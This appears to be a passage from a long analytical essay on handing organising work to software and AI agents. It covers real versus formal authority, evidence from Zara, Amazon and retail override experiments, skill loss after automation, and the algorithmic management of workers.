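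The low rates are less reassuring for organising and allocative work, mainly because the method rates each conversation separately. A lesser concern is that two of the researchers worked for Anthropic. The method gives its lowest rating for distorted action when the AI helps only with low-stakes or technical tasks. A request to reorder the groceries would nearly always get that rating, and correctly, but the method can miss a pattern that builds up over many requests. The family that ate beef for a year because its agent kept ordering it would produce fifty such requests, or none if the agent had stopped asking.

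## Who decides when people can overrule the system

Someone with an AI shopping agent can refuse a purchase, and a ward manager can usually change a rota drawn up by software. Supporters of delegation rely heavily on this right to overrule when they argue that people stay in charge, but people may hardly ever use it. Economists studying human bosses and subordinates explained why in the 1990s, and their explanation is less gloomy than critics of delegation might expect.

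### Why people approve what they could refuse

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how people can keep formal authority over a decision but lose real authority. Shareholders can overrule a company's board on some matters, but the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose. This happens without anyone breaking a rule, because each superior knows less about the decision than the people below, and a superior who overrules them blindly may pick something worse.

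A simplified version of their model shows what happens when the subordinate is software. Suppose a shop manager has to choose a supplier, and the best one is worth B to her. If she studies the market, she finds the best supplier with probability E. Studying costs her BE²/2, so each increase in that probability costs more than the last. The software finds a suitable supplier with probability e. Its choice is worth only a share α of B, perhaps because its designers cared more about price and less about reliability than she does.

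If she knows the best supplier, she chooses it, whatever the software proposes. If she doesn't, she accepts the proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a supplier picked at random could be a disaster. If neither of them finds anyone, she gets nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − BE²/2.

Studying a little more raises her chance of getting B. But she would often have got something anyway, worth αeB on average, so the gain from finding the best supplier herself is only B − αeB. The cost of studying a little more is BE. She stops where the two are equal, which gives

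E = 1 − αe.

The more often the software finds an answer, and the closer its choices are to hers, the less she looks for herself. With α at 0.9, an improvement in the software has these effects:

| | Weaker software (e = 0.5) | Better software (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions she settles herself | 55% | 14.5% |
| Decisions the software settles | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| Decisions in which neither finds a supplier | 22.5% | 4.3% |
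| Cost of her effort | 0.15B | 0.01B |
| Her net payoff | 0.60B | 0.87B |

Her right to overrule the software is the same in both columns. She makes about a quarter as many decisions as before and is 44 per cent better off. The critics are right that control moves to whoever does the work, even when nobody's formal rights change, but that does not mean she is worse off.

Better software can never make her worse off in this model, because she could ignore the improvement and study as much as before. That remains true if she also enjoys choosing for herself, as some participants in the betting experiments seemed to, although she would then study more.

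This comforting result assumes that she knows α. In practice, she learns how far the software's choices differ from hers by comparing its proposals with the best supplier, which she can do only when both she and the software have found one. That happens in more than one decision in four with the weaker software, but in only about one in seven with the better software.

She also has more to lose when the agent is better, so an outside check on it is worth more. Suppose the software company starts taking commission from suppliers, and α drops from 0.9 to 0.3 without her noticing, so she studies no more than before. Her payoff falls from 0.60B to 0.47B with the weaker software, and from 0.87B to 0.38B with the better software, which leaves her worse off than the weaker software would.

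### Overload and hurry

People also approve more when they have too much to check. Suppose the manager divides her attention equally among ten such decisions. In the model her total effort stays the same, so she finds the best option in 5.5 per cent of cases instead of 55. The weaker software then settles 47 per cent of the decisions, about twice its earlier share, although it has not improved. Another 47 per cent go unsettled.

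Time pressure has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole considered a boss who loses sales for every day she spends investigating a new product. The sooner the product will be obsolete, the less she investigates before approving it. They compare this to outside examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished, and then have little choice but to pass it.

The model also covers agents that act without asking first. A boss will reverse a decision only if it harms her more than reversing it would. If an agent buys a $5 bottle of the wrong shampoo and returning it takes half an hour, most families will keep it.

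Managers have a good reason to let human subordinates have their way, since a buyer whose boss overrules most of his proposals stops putting much effort into them. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a well-run firm should overload its managers a little, so that staff know the boss has no time to meddle. Software searches just as thoroughly after being overruled a hundred times, so a person supervising it has less reason to hold back than a person supervising people.

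Evidence from the fashion retailer Zara only partly supports the overload prediction. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the managers who set Zara's clearance prices in each country, usually every week. Software recommended the markdowns. A prototype raised revenue by almost 6 per cent in a 2008 trial, but managers often ignored the software after its full launch in 2010.

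Overloaded people can save effort by relying on habit as well as by accepting the software's recommendations. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra price to set made a manager 6.8 per cent more likely to depart from the recommendation. These managers seem to have fallen back on an old rule of thumb that merged price categories, which left fewer prices to think about. Managers of franchised stores showed a weak tendency to follow the software more closely when they had more prices to set.

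### Keeping an employee's eyes open

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an employer who must give the final say to either an AI system or an employee. In the model, the AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, because the employee has aims of their own. But the employee can make an effort to learn useful information about the options, and has less reason to do so if the AI will make the decision.

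Aghion and Tirole's framework shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an employee, like the shop manager, finds each extra bit of effort harder than the last, and someone else's choice prevails in four cases out of five. The employee then learns the answer in only one case out of five, because effort is wasted whenever the other person's choice prevails.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer who needs the employee's effort is more likely to give the employee the final say, even though the AI is better aligned with the employer's aims. The employer will also spend less on making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased one. Unreliability can help because people keep paying attention when they cannot count on the AI for an answer. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger of losing that attention to falling asleep at the wheel.

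Few firms would knowingly buy a worse system to keep their staff alert, and there are cheaper ways to do it. Airports, for example, insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. The argument is also purely theoretical, and it doesn't apply where an employee has nothing to add. A person who reorders toilet brushes probably knows nothing that the sales data leave out, while a buyer who talks to suppliers every week may know a great deal.

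### Hands off the Wheel

Amazon's vendor managers were buyers of that kind. Each dealt with particular brands, decided how much of their goods to buy and which warehouses to put them in, and negotiated the price. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, reports that senior leaders began asking in 2012 whether people needed to do this. A machine-learning team tested forecasting formulas on the previous year's orders and compared the results with what staff had done. When the forecasts were good enough, the team added them to the managers' ordering tools as advice.

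In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and Amazon's leaders set high targets for the share of actions that should involve no person. According to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, managers could at first easily change an order. They ordered more if a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign, which was information the algorithm could not have had. As the algorithms proved accurate, Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes and expected people to justify them. Some changes needed approval from a category manager, who was much more senior.

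Negotiation was automated next. Brands used to call their vendor manager at Amazon to arrange a "lightning deal", a short sale on the site. From about 2016 they logged in to a portal instead, and software determined whether Amazon would take the deal and how many units it would buy. Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to find out who has real authority in an organisation is to see whom people court. By that measure, the vendor managers had lost much of their authority.

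The supplier model explains only the first stage. While the forecasts were advice, managers had the same right to overrule them as before, but good reason to use it less. The targets and approval rules then restricted that right. A manager who knew about an advertising campaign might now let a bad order through because challenging it was too much trouble.

It also matters whose agency is in question. The vendor managers had only ever decided on Amazon's behalf. The executives above them saw them as well-informed subordinates whose choices were hard to check. Software let those executives take back control they had held mostly in name, so most of the control the vendor managers lost went to their bosses.

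Most of the buyers seem to have kept a livelihood. According to a second excerpt in TheWrap, those who stayed became "more auditors than doers" and looked for faults in the data used for the forecasts. When the software kept getting white socks wrong, a review found that Amazon's records contained 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings. Ralf Herbrich, who led the machine-learning team, said a vendor manager who once handled a few hundred products might now handle between 10,000 and 100,000. Amazon said he meant these numbers only as an example. If they are roughly right, a manager could check only a tiny fraction of the orders.

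Many others moved to jobs developing new products and services. One former vendor manager told Kantrowitz that a category that had 12 people two years earlier now had three, and that almost everyone he had known in retail had become a product or program manager. The Bloomberg report, however, mentions a rare round of layoffs and a series of senior departures, and describes the remaining work as less interesting.

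Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager at Amazon from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the algorithms were "a better model", and workers were generally glad to be rid of the inventory spreadsheets. But she told Kantrowitz that working out what to order for a big holiday was the buyer's job, and that Amazon was slowly taking it away.

The evidence about what happened to the staff is thin, since it comes mainly from LinkedIn profiles and a few former employees. The outcome also depended on Amazon's growth. Product and program manager jobs were its fastest-growing at the time, and a firm that was not expanding would have had fewer jobs to move people into.

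### What overrides were worth

Neither account gives figures on whether the buyers' overrides did any harm. An American chain of car-parts shops measured the effect of its own buyers' overrides in an experiment. Its software flagged poorly selling parts for removal from particular stores to free shelf space. Buyers at head office overruled it more than half the time and kept the parts.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial by a retailer that wanted to know whether its buyers had useful knowledge or were just being stubborn when they overrode the system. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

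For parts that had recently come on the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 per cent, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The average was negative because most of the more than 30,000 products in the 12-month trial were mature or in decline. A retailer with a newer range could have run the same trial and found that overrides raised profitability overall.

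The researchers attribute this to private information that buyers had about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer, who gets parts directly from the manufacturer. The retailer's software has no sales history for these parts, but the manufacturer knows what dealers are ordering. Buyers learned about these orders by talking to their contacts, and interviews confirmed that they did so all the time. For a part that has been on sale for years, the software already has the sales record, and the buyer's contacts add little.

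In a later trial, merchants at a spare-parts chain could alter the demand forecast fed into the stocking software, rather than the software's final decision (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). Profitability was 4.92 per cent higher than with no human intervention.

Changing the forecast might work better than changing the decision because the software can still balance leftovers against missed sales. A shopkeeper who hears about a street festival on Saturday could tell the software to expect 30 more customers and let it work out the bread order. If she changed the order directly, she would have to do that calculation in her head. Herbrich described the same shift at Amazon, where staff stopped setting the number of units and started correcting the inputs. The two trials differed in other ways, though, so they do not prove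 that changing the forecast is always better.

Private knowledge does not guarantee a better forecast. The appendix to Kesavan and colleagues explains why. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the change a merchant makes to it. The variance of the error afterwards is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

Every adjustment adds some variance of its own, the middle term. It improves the forecast only if the merchant tends to push against the software's errors strongly enough to make up for that, which requires

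cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

(This ignores any constant bias, which was small here.) Lowering a forecast by 10 units helps only if it was more than 5 units too high. If it was 3 too high, the merchant was right that it was too high, but the adjustment leaves it 7 too low. At this retailer the adjustments added a variance of 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181 for the overall variance to fall. It was −2,065, and the overall variance fell by about 1,768.

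Most of the benefit came from a small share of the products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the gross margin each had earned in the previous year. The top tenth accounted for about two thirds of the net gain from human adjustments, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. Adjustments reduced profit on some products in the lower half. The 24 merchants presumably took more care where more money was at stake, as the supplier model would predict. A firm could therefore ask merchants to review only new products and the most valuable existing ones, and leave the rest to the software.

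### Amazon's warehouse software

In 2026 a dispute about overrides arose in Amazon's warehouses, this time over where staff should work. The public account comes from Business Insider, which drew on internal documents and Slack messages, and other outlets have summarised its reporting.

A tool called Full Facility Load Balancing rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). If a manager spends ten minutes walking the floor to check one suggestion, the tool will have made about three more by the time they return. The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon called those figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

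Some managers kept ignoring the recommendations. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's July report, describes managers asking engineers to switch off the automated staffing controls. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager wrote asking for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. The manager couldn't turn it off directly, but a product manager suspended it within minutes.

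They mostly complained about things the software could not detect. They said it reacted too strongly to brief dips in the number of packages and took people away from areas that urgently needed them. One manager complained that the staffing changes left packages circulating round the building instead of being dealt with the first time. Another asked whether the algorithm took into account that a very large, strong man could clear a backlog faster than a small woman of 67.

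The internal documents put much of the blame on managers, describing overstaffing, edits to time records that hid hours, and use of loopholes in the rules. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, likewise reports that managers worried about having too few people to keep up their own area's productivity. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a manager who keeps spare staff for this reason gets a private benefit at the company's expense. The documents concluded that good recommendations would not be enough while managers could disregard them. They set enforcement as the goal for 2026, with fewer manual changes as one measure of success.

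An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that this account's central premise was incorrect and that the company was only testing the technology in a small number of American warehouses. According to Amazon, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and the software gave them better information. IT之家 reports that Amazon also said some of the quoted material came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations, that the Slack channel included only a handful of managers, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

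Both accounts could be accurate. Managers may have had the final say in July while a planning document proposed limiting that power later. Hands off the Wheel also began with advice that people could easily override. But plans change, particularly during a pilot, and a document that sets a goal for 2026 does not show that Amazon enforced it.

Amazon's planners had a serious argument for enforcement, writing in the documents that without it they could not really measure how accurate the algorithm was. If managers change half the staffing plans, nobody learns how the originals would have worked. The car-parts retailer solved this problem by keeping overrides but ignoring them in a random selection of stores and comparing the results. Amazon could similarly enforce the software's plans on randomly chosen shifts. Counting each manual change as a failure would not show how accurate the algorithm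 is, because the count would fall just as fast if managers gave up good overrides as if they gave up bad ones.

### Mistakes, knowledge and different aims

People who build these systems often see an override as an error to remove, while the people who use them often see it as a way to apply knowledge the system lacks. The experiments support the first view for some products and the second for others. People may also override a system because they disagree with its goal, which is much harder to detect in the results.

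Imagine four warehouse managers who each keep two extra people in the packing area after the software has told them to move them:

| Her reason | Effect on the firm's labour costs | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| She has always staffed packing this way | Higher | Show her how other shifts compare |
| She knows that a late lorry is about to arrive | Lower, since it avoids overtime later | Let her add the lorry to the forecast |
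| She wants her own area to hit its target | Higher | Change the way the firm judges her |
| She thinks the pace is too hard on older staff | Higher | Have someone with authority decide what pace is acceptable |

The firm's cost data would identify the manager who knew about the lorry, at least on average over many shifts, but would not distinguish among the other three. An analyst who looked only at costs would recommend taking the override away from all three, although one of them had raised a legitimate question about how the firm treats people.

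Zara is a fairly clear example of managers making mistakes. Its managers were supposed to maximise revenue, but they paid more attention to how quickly stock was running out. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found no sign that the software had overlooked costs or incentives that mattered to the managers. Adding the revenue figure to their screens changed little. When Zara also gave them a benchmark for comparison, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 per cent. Zara had deliberately left managers free to deviate, and they kept that freedom after the change.

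That verdict depends on everyone agreeing that revenue was the goal. In the car-parts trial, the buyers' overrides kept slow-selling parts on the shelves, including some for old cars. The retailer lost money on this, but a driver whose old car had broken down could get the part that day. There is no evidence that the buyers were thinking of that driver. Even if they were, the overrides would have reduced profit just as much, and the experiment would have recorded the drop as a cost of human judgement.

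Profit cannot settle such a case because the dispute is about whether to put profit first. If the shopkeeper cuts the software's order from 113 loaves to 100, her average profit falls by about 2.4 per cent, whether she does so because she hates waste or because she has misjudged demand. She owns the shop, so she is entitled to give up that profit to waste less bread.

A warehouse manager has a weaker claim. Her employers are entitled, within the law, to decide what the warehouse is for, and she can't simply replace their aims with her own. The workers she moves around have interests too, but nobody chose her to represent them. Her disagreement still matters, because she may be the only person who both sees how a staffing plan affects a 67-year-old worker and is in a position to say so.

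Firms can often find out which kind of override they are dealing with by asking. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several cases in which people improved an algorithm after learning why its users kept departing from it. Amazon's buyers also had to give reasons, but the requirement mainly deterred them from overriding the system. It probably matters most whether a good reason ever changes the software. If it never does, managers have little to gain from honesty, and some will quietly edit the time records instead. A manager who hides two hours of extra staffing to spare an older worker may get through the shift, but whoever sets the pace of work won't learn that it was too fast.

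## Whether people can take the work back once skills have faded

A warehouse manager can correct a bad staffing plan only if she can still recognise one and draw up something better. Critics of delegation expect that ability to fade, which is their main reason for thinking that lost control is hard to recover. Their argument has four steps:

1. People keep the skill of organising by practising it.
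2. Delegation removes most of the practice.
3. Afterwards the system needs a person only in unusual cases, which demand the most skill.
4. The right to take over is therefore worth little by the time anyone has to use it.

The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. She noted that an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. Skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the plant like a beginner. That person also takes over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge thought much the same applied to scheduling and to diagnosing faults.

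Operators who step in suddenly also lack a picture of what is going on. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge also worried about later generations, who would supervise automated plants without ever having run them by hand, as the first supervisors had. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening.

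The third step is weaker for most organising work than for running a plant or flying an aircraft. A pilot may have seconds to respond, but a shop manager whose ordering software fails on Monday can repeat last week's order and spend the evening working out a better one. A hospital can't reuse last week's rota as easily, because it would give shifts to nurses who are now on leave.

### What happened to endoscopists

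The most discussed measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Late in 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Because they used it only on some days, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

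The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than lost skill may explain the drop, though. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the spare capacity from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many diagnostic examinations as before, including those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, although adjusting for age and sex made little difference. With the AI on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than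 they had found unaided a few months earlier. This could be because the later patients were healthier, or because the doctors had lost more skill than the AI made up for.

A Norwegian trial designed to test for this found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI. After it was removed, they were no better or worse than at the start, allowing for differences between patients.

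The trial was too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The October 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, covering three years and more than 4,700 examinations at one centre. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it even without AI, and weaker ones neither improved nor declined. Some of the study's researchers had developed the AI system.

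*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the Polish result a contested first signal, which seems fair. The result also has limited relevance to organising work, because the doctors still steered the instrument and searched the screen themselves while using the AI. A manager whose agent orders stock on its own gets no such practice, so she could lose more skill than the endoscopists did.

### Pilots, planners and accountants

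Pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and their experience suggests that thinking skills fade faster than manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even with little recent practice. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. When they navigated without the flight computer, which none of them practised even occasionally, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by more than 4,600 feet on average.

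The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it cannot show how much automation contributed to the pilots' difficulties. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks, so attentive supervision may preserve some of the skill.

Organising work is more like navigating an aircraft than handling its controls, and it is even more like flight planning. In *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018), participants did planning calculations in five sessions, two weeks apart, and one group used an automated aid in the three middle sessions. Skill at calculation and estimation declined over the nine weeks, and using the aid did not maintain it. After a spell without practice, people took longer to do the calculations by hand and found them harder.

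Hardly anyone has run a test like this on schedulers, buyers or managers. Recent research mostly examines how people perform while they still have the AI. In a classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), for example, participants ordered stock with authority divided in different ways between them and the software. The interviews with recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) are slightly more relevant. Some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of their job without AI, and one had not noticed that AI had changed the criteria for judging applicants. Other recruiters used AI to learn new skills.

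The most informative case is a Finnish firm that stopped using its automation. For *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed the firm's accountants, who had relied for years on software that worked out how clients should write off equipment and buildings, and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a more general system. The accountants could not say which features they needed, because they did not know everything the old software did. Nobody did one step in the process for two years, and the accountants found out only when the balance sheet did not match. One accountant had forgotten how to do the calculations, and another, who had started the work after the software arrived, had never learned.

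The firm's staff recovered the lost skill by studying the rules, copying the old software's forms into spreadsheets, checking new results against old records and writing manuals for each other. An accountant who had once done this work on the side now spent most of her time on it. Only three people at the firm had used both systems, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that staff can relearn a lost skill when the work allows time for late corrections.

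*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account of the same firm. Relying on the software made staff complacent, so they paid less attention to the task, and as their skill declined they relied on the software more. The paper describes this cycle as harmless if the skill is obsolete, but harmful if staff remain answerable for work they no longer understand.

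*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a similar loop mathematically. In the model, skill grows with practice and decays without it, and people rely more on the AI the better it performs compared with them. The long-run result depends partly on where they start. A planner who is slightly better than the software may keep planning and improve, while a colleague who is slightly worse than the software hands over the work and falls further behind.

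### Forgotten reasons and locked records

Practice restores a person's skill, but an organisation can also lose the reasons behind its rules or become dependent on a supplier. Suppose a hospital's rota software suddenly stops working:

| What the hospital has lost | What happens | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's skill | She knows the rules, but takes three days over the rota and leaves gaps | Regular practice |
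| The reasons behind the rules | She finishes quickly, but drops an extra nurse on Thursday nights whom the ward turns out to need | A record of why each rule exists |
| Independence from the supplier | She could do the job well, but cannot get at the staff records | Her own copy of the data |

The Thursday nurse might be there because a nearby clinic sends over its most difficult patients that evening. If the person who knew this has left, even someone skilled at drawing up rotas won't be able to work it out. Without knowing the reason, nobody can tell whether the rule is out of date, so if the clinic closes, the hospital may go on paying for a nurse it no longer needs.

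In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) use "uninvention" to mean the loss of knowledge when firms automate a process they do not fully understand. They want firms to record the reasoning behind decisions in a form that both people and AI can use. An AI agent could help, since it can easily log every instruction. But an instruction such as "add a nurse on Thursdays" doesn't include the reason, which somebody has to supply while they still remember it. Firms were losing such reasons long before AI, whenever an experienced clerk retired.

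A customer can still depend on a supplier after giving up its product. After the Finnish firm dropped the software, it bought advice on its hardest cases from the software's maker. Suppliers can also raise prices or close a service. When Microsoft shut the calendar app Sunrise in 2016, users lost little, because their appointments were stored in Google, Apple or Microsoft accounts that other apps could read. But Revolv, a $300 hub for controlling lights and other household devices, stopped working that year when Nest, a sister company of Google, turned off its servers.

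The cost of leaving also limits how much a supplier can overcharge. If moving to an equally good rival would take the shop manager 60 hours of re-entering records and correcting mistakes, and she values an hour at 20, her supplier can charge her up to 1,200 more in total than the rival before she gains by switching. If she has also forgotten how to order by hand, she can no longer credibly threaten to go back to it.

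### What it costs to stay able to take over

Supporters of delegation reply that people have given up many skills, such as washing clothes by hand, and few regret it. Giving up a skill is reasonable when the replacement is dependable or its failure would do little harm. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary, but resumed in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS.

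A skill is worth keeping, then, if the expected harm from lacking it outweighs the time spent practising it. Practice can take fairly little time. Suppose the shop manager, whose agent saves her two hours a week, does the ordering by hand one week in ten. If she is as quick as she used to be, she gives up a tenth of the saving, or about 10 of the 104 hours she gains each year. If ordering by hand now takes her six hours a week instead of four, she gives up a fifth.

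Even that much practice may not be worthwhile for a shop. If the agent fails for two weeks every five years, and ordering by hand takes an unpractised manager eight hours a week but a practised one four, practice saves her eight hours during the failure. The practice itself takes about 52 hours over the five years, so she would do better without it. It could easily be worthwhile for a hospital, where gaps in the rota can harm patients. Practice also helps people recognise bad proposals while the system is working, and that benefit may be larger than being ready for a breakdown.

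Nobody has established whether one week in ten is enough for a planner. Casner and colleagues explain that American rules let pilots go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months before they lose the right to fly by instruments, which takes more thought. The content of the practice also matters, because ordering bread by hand in an ordinary week teaches little about ordering it during a flood. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or else simulators, which can include rare events. Because nobody can simulate a fault they have not imagined, she also wanted training to cover general strategies.

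*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems deliberately give people some tasks that AI could do more efficiently, and give junior staff tasks just beyond what they can already manage. Rotating staff through the manual work would spread the skill, so that it isn't lost when one person leaves. These measures depend on an employer who keeps paying for practice in years when nothing goes wrong, and a manager short of staff will be tempted to cancel it. Workers may be keener to do the work by hand. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched it to manual.

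AI might also teach people the work it takes over. The evidence from endoscopy is mixed, since the good detectors in Okumura's study kept improving while the Norwegian trainees retained no measurable gain. Explanations alone may not be enough. The Finnish accountants rarely opened their software's built-in guide to its logic, and one joked that the software was "so perfect" that she didn't need to think about such things.

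People probably learn more if they have to commit to an answer before they see the system's. The shop manager could work out two of her 20 weekly orders before looking at the agent's proposals. Each would take her 12 minutes instead of 6, adding 12 minutes a week, again a tenth of the time she saves. The week's sales would give her some idea of whether her orders or the agent's were better.

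## When people are the resource being allocated

A shop manager who lets software order the bread gives up some control over bread, but if she also lets it set the rota, it determines how her staff spend their evenings. She saves hours, while an assistant may lose the chance to plan his week. Her ability to take the task back is little help to him, since he wasn't the one who delegated it. He cares whether he learns his hours in time, whether he can turn a shift down, and whether anyone will listen if he has a reason.

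Algorithmic management is researchers' term for using software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate workers. Taylor's planning clerks did similar work with instruction cards, but they could not redo the plan every few minutes.

### From a forecast to a shift

Scheduling software usually starts by forecasting how many customers will come in each hour, using past sales, the calendar, the weather and planned promotions. It then converts customers into staff:

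staff needed = (customers per hour × minutes of work per customer) / (60 × share of the hour staff should be busy).

Suppose a shop expects 60 customers an hour from noon until two on Saturday, and 36 an hour from two until six. Each customer takes 4 minutes of work, and the chain wants staff busy 80 per cent of the time, or 48 minutes an hour. The shop needs five people (240/48) until two and three (144/48) after that. If all five worked from noon to six, the shop would pay for 30 hours. By following the forecast it pays for 22, which saves 120 at a wage of 15 an hour. Two assistants lose that 120 between them, because each works two hours instead of six and earns 30 instead of 90. The shop has no duty to pay for idle time, but a two-hour shift may hardly be worth the cost of travelling to work.

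The 4 minutes allowed per customer matter as much as the forecast, and staff may never see that figure. If head office changes it to 3, the formula gives four people at lunchtime. Customers still take 4 minutes each, so all four staff will be busy for the whole two hours.

Next, the program assigns workers to the slots based on their availability and training, the rest the law requires and who would be owed overtime pay. A student who is free only on Saturdays may get very few hours, so people have a reason to say they are always free, even though that makes it harder to arrange childcare or a second job.

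The program revises the plan on the day. If rain cuts the lunchtime forecast to 40 customers an hour, the shop needs four people instead of five, and one of them loses a shift. Some chains handled such changes by putting staff on call. A shop assistant kept the evening free, rang to ask whether she was needed, and earned nothing if she wasn't.

### Notice, choice and a hearing

Workers can easily tell when a rota arrives late, but some never learn that a decision has gone against them. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who gradually stop getting invitations from clients. Rankings and ratings affect who gets the offers. Freelancers ranked near the bottom do not see the jobs that went to those at the top, so they have nothing definite to complain about.

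Workers may also have a formal right to refuse jobs but be unable to risk using it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, draw on Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers described taking rides they thought unsafe because a refusal could hurt their ratings and endanger their accounts. Low pay can have the same effect even if the software doesn't penalise refusals, because few people on a very low income can afford to wait for a better job. In a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, which the paper also cites, people earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

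The food delivery company Deliveroo let Italian couriers with the best attendance records book their shifts first, and the others chose from the rest. Couriers had no real chance to explain an absence. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled the system unlawful because it penalised couriers who had missed work through illness or a strike in the same way as those who had simply not turned up.

A hearing can often change the result. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The rate among all platform workers could be much lower, because Human Rights Watch campaigns on this issue and people who have lost an account may be more likely to answer such a survey.

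### What managers report

Algorithmic management has spread well beyond delivery apps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six member countries about 15 kinds of tool, from software that allocates work schedules to software that tracks a worker's location.

| Share of managers whose firms use tools to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
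|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The definition is broad enough to include tools that don't use AI, such as a program that only records when people arrive. Even so, more than three quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools.

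Among managers who used the tools, 60 per cent said their own decisions had improved. They credited better information, faster decisions and, more surprisingly, greater autonomy. This is good evidence that delegation can give the organiser more control as well as less work. The survey did not cover the people being organised, so it is not direct evidence about them.

However, nearly two thirds of managers using the tools had at least one concern on their workers' behalf. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28 per cent), followed by not being able to follow the software's logic and by poor protection of workers' health (27 per cent each). A manager who cannot follow the logic is unlikely to be able to give a worker a useful explanation of why he got the Saturday night shift.

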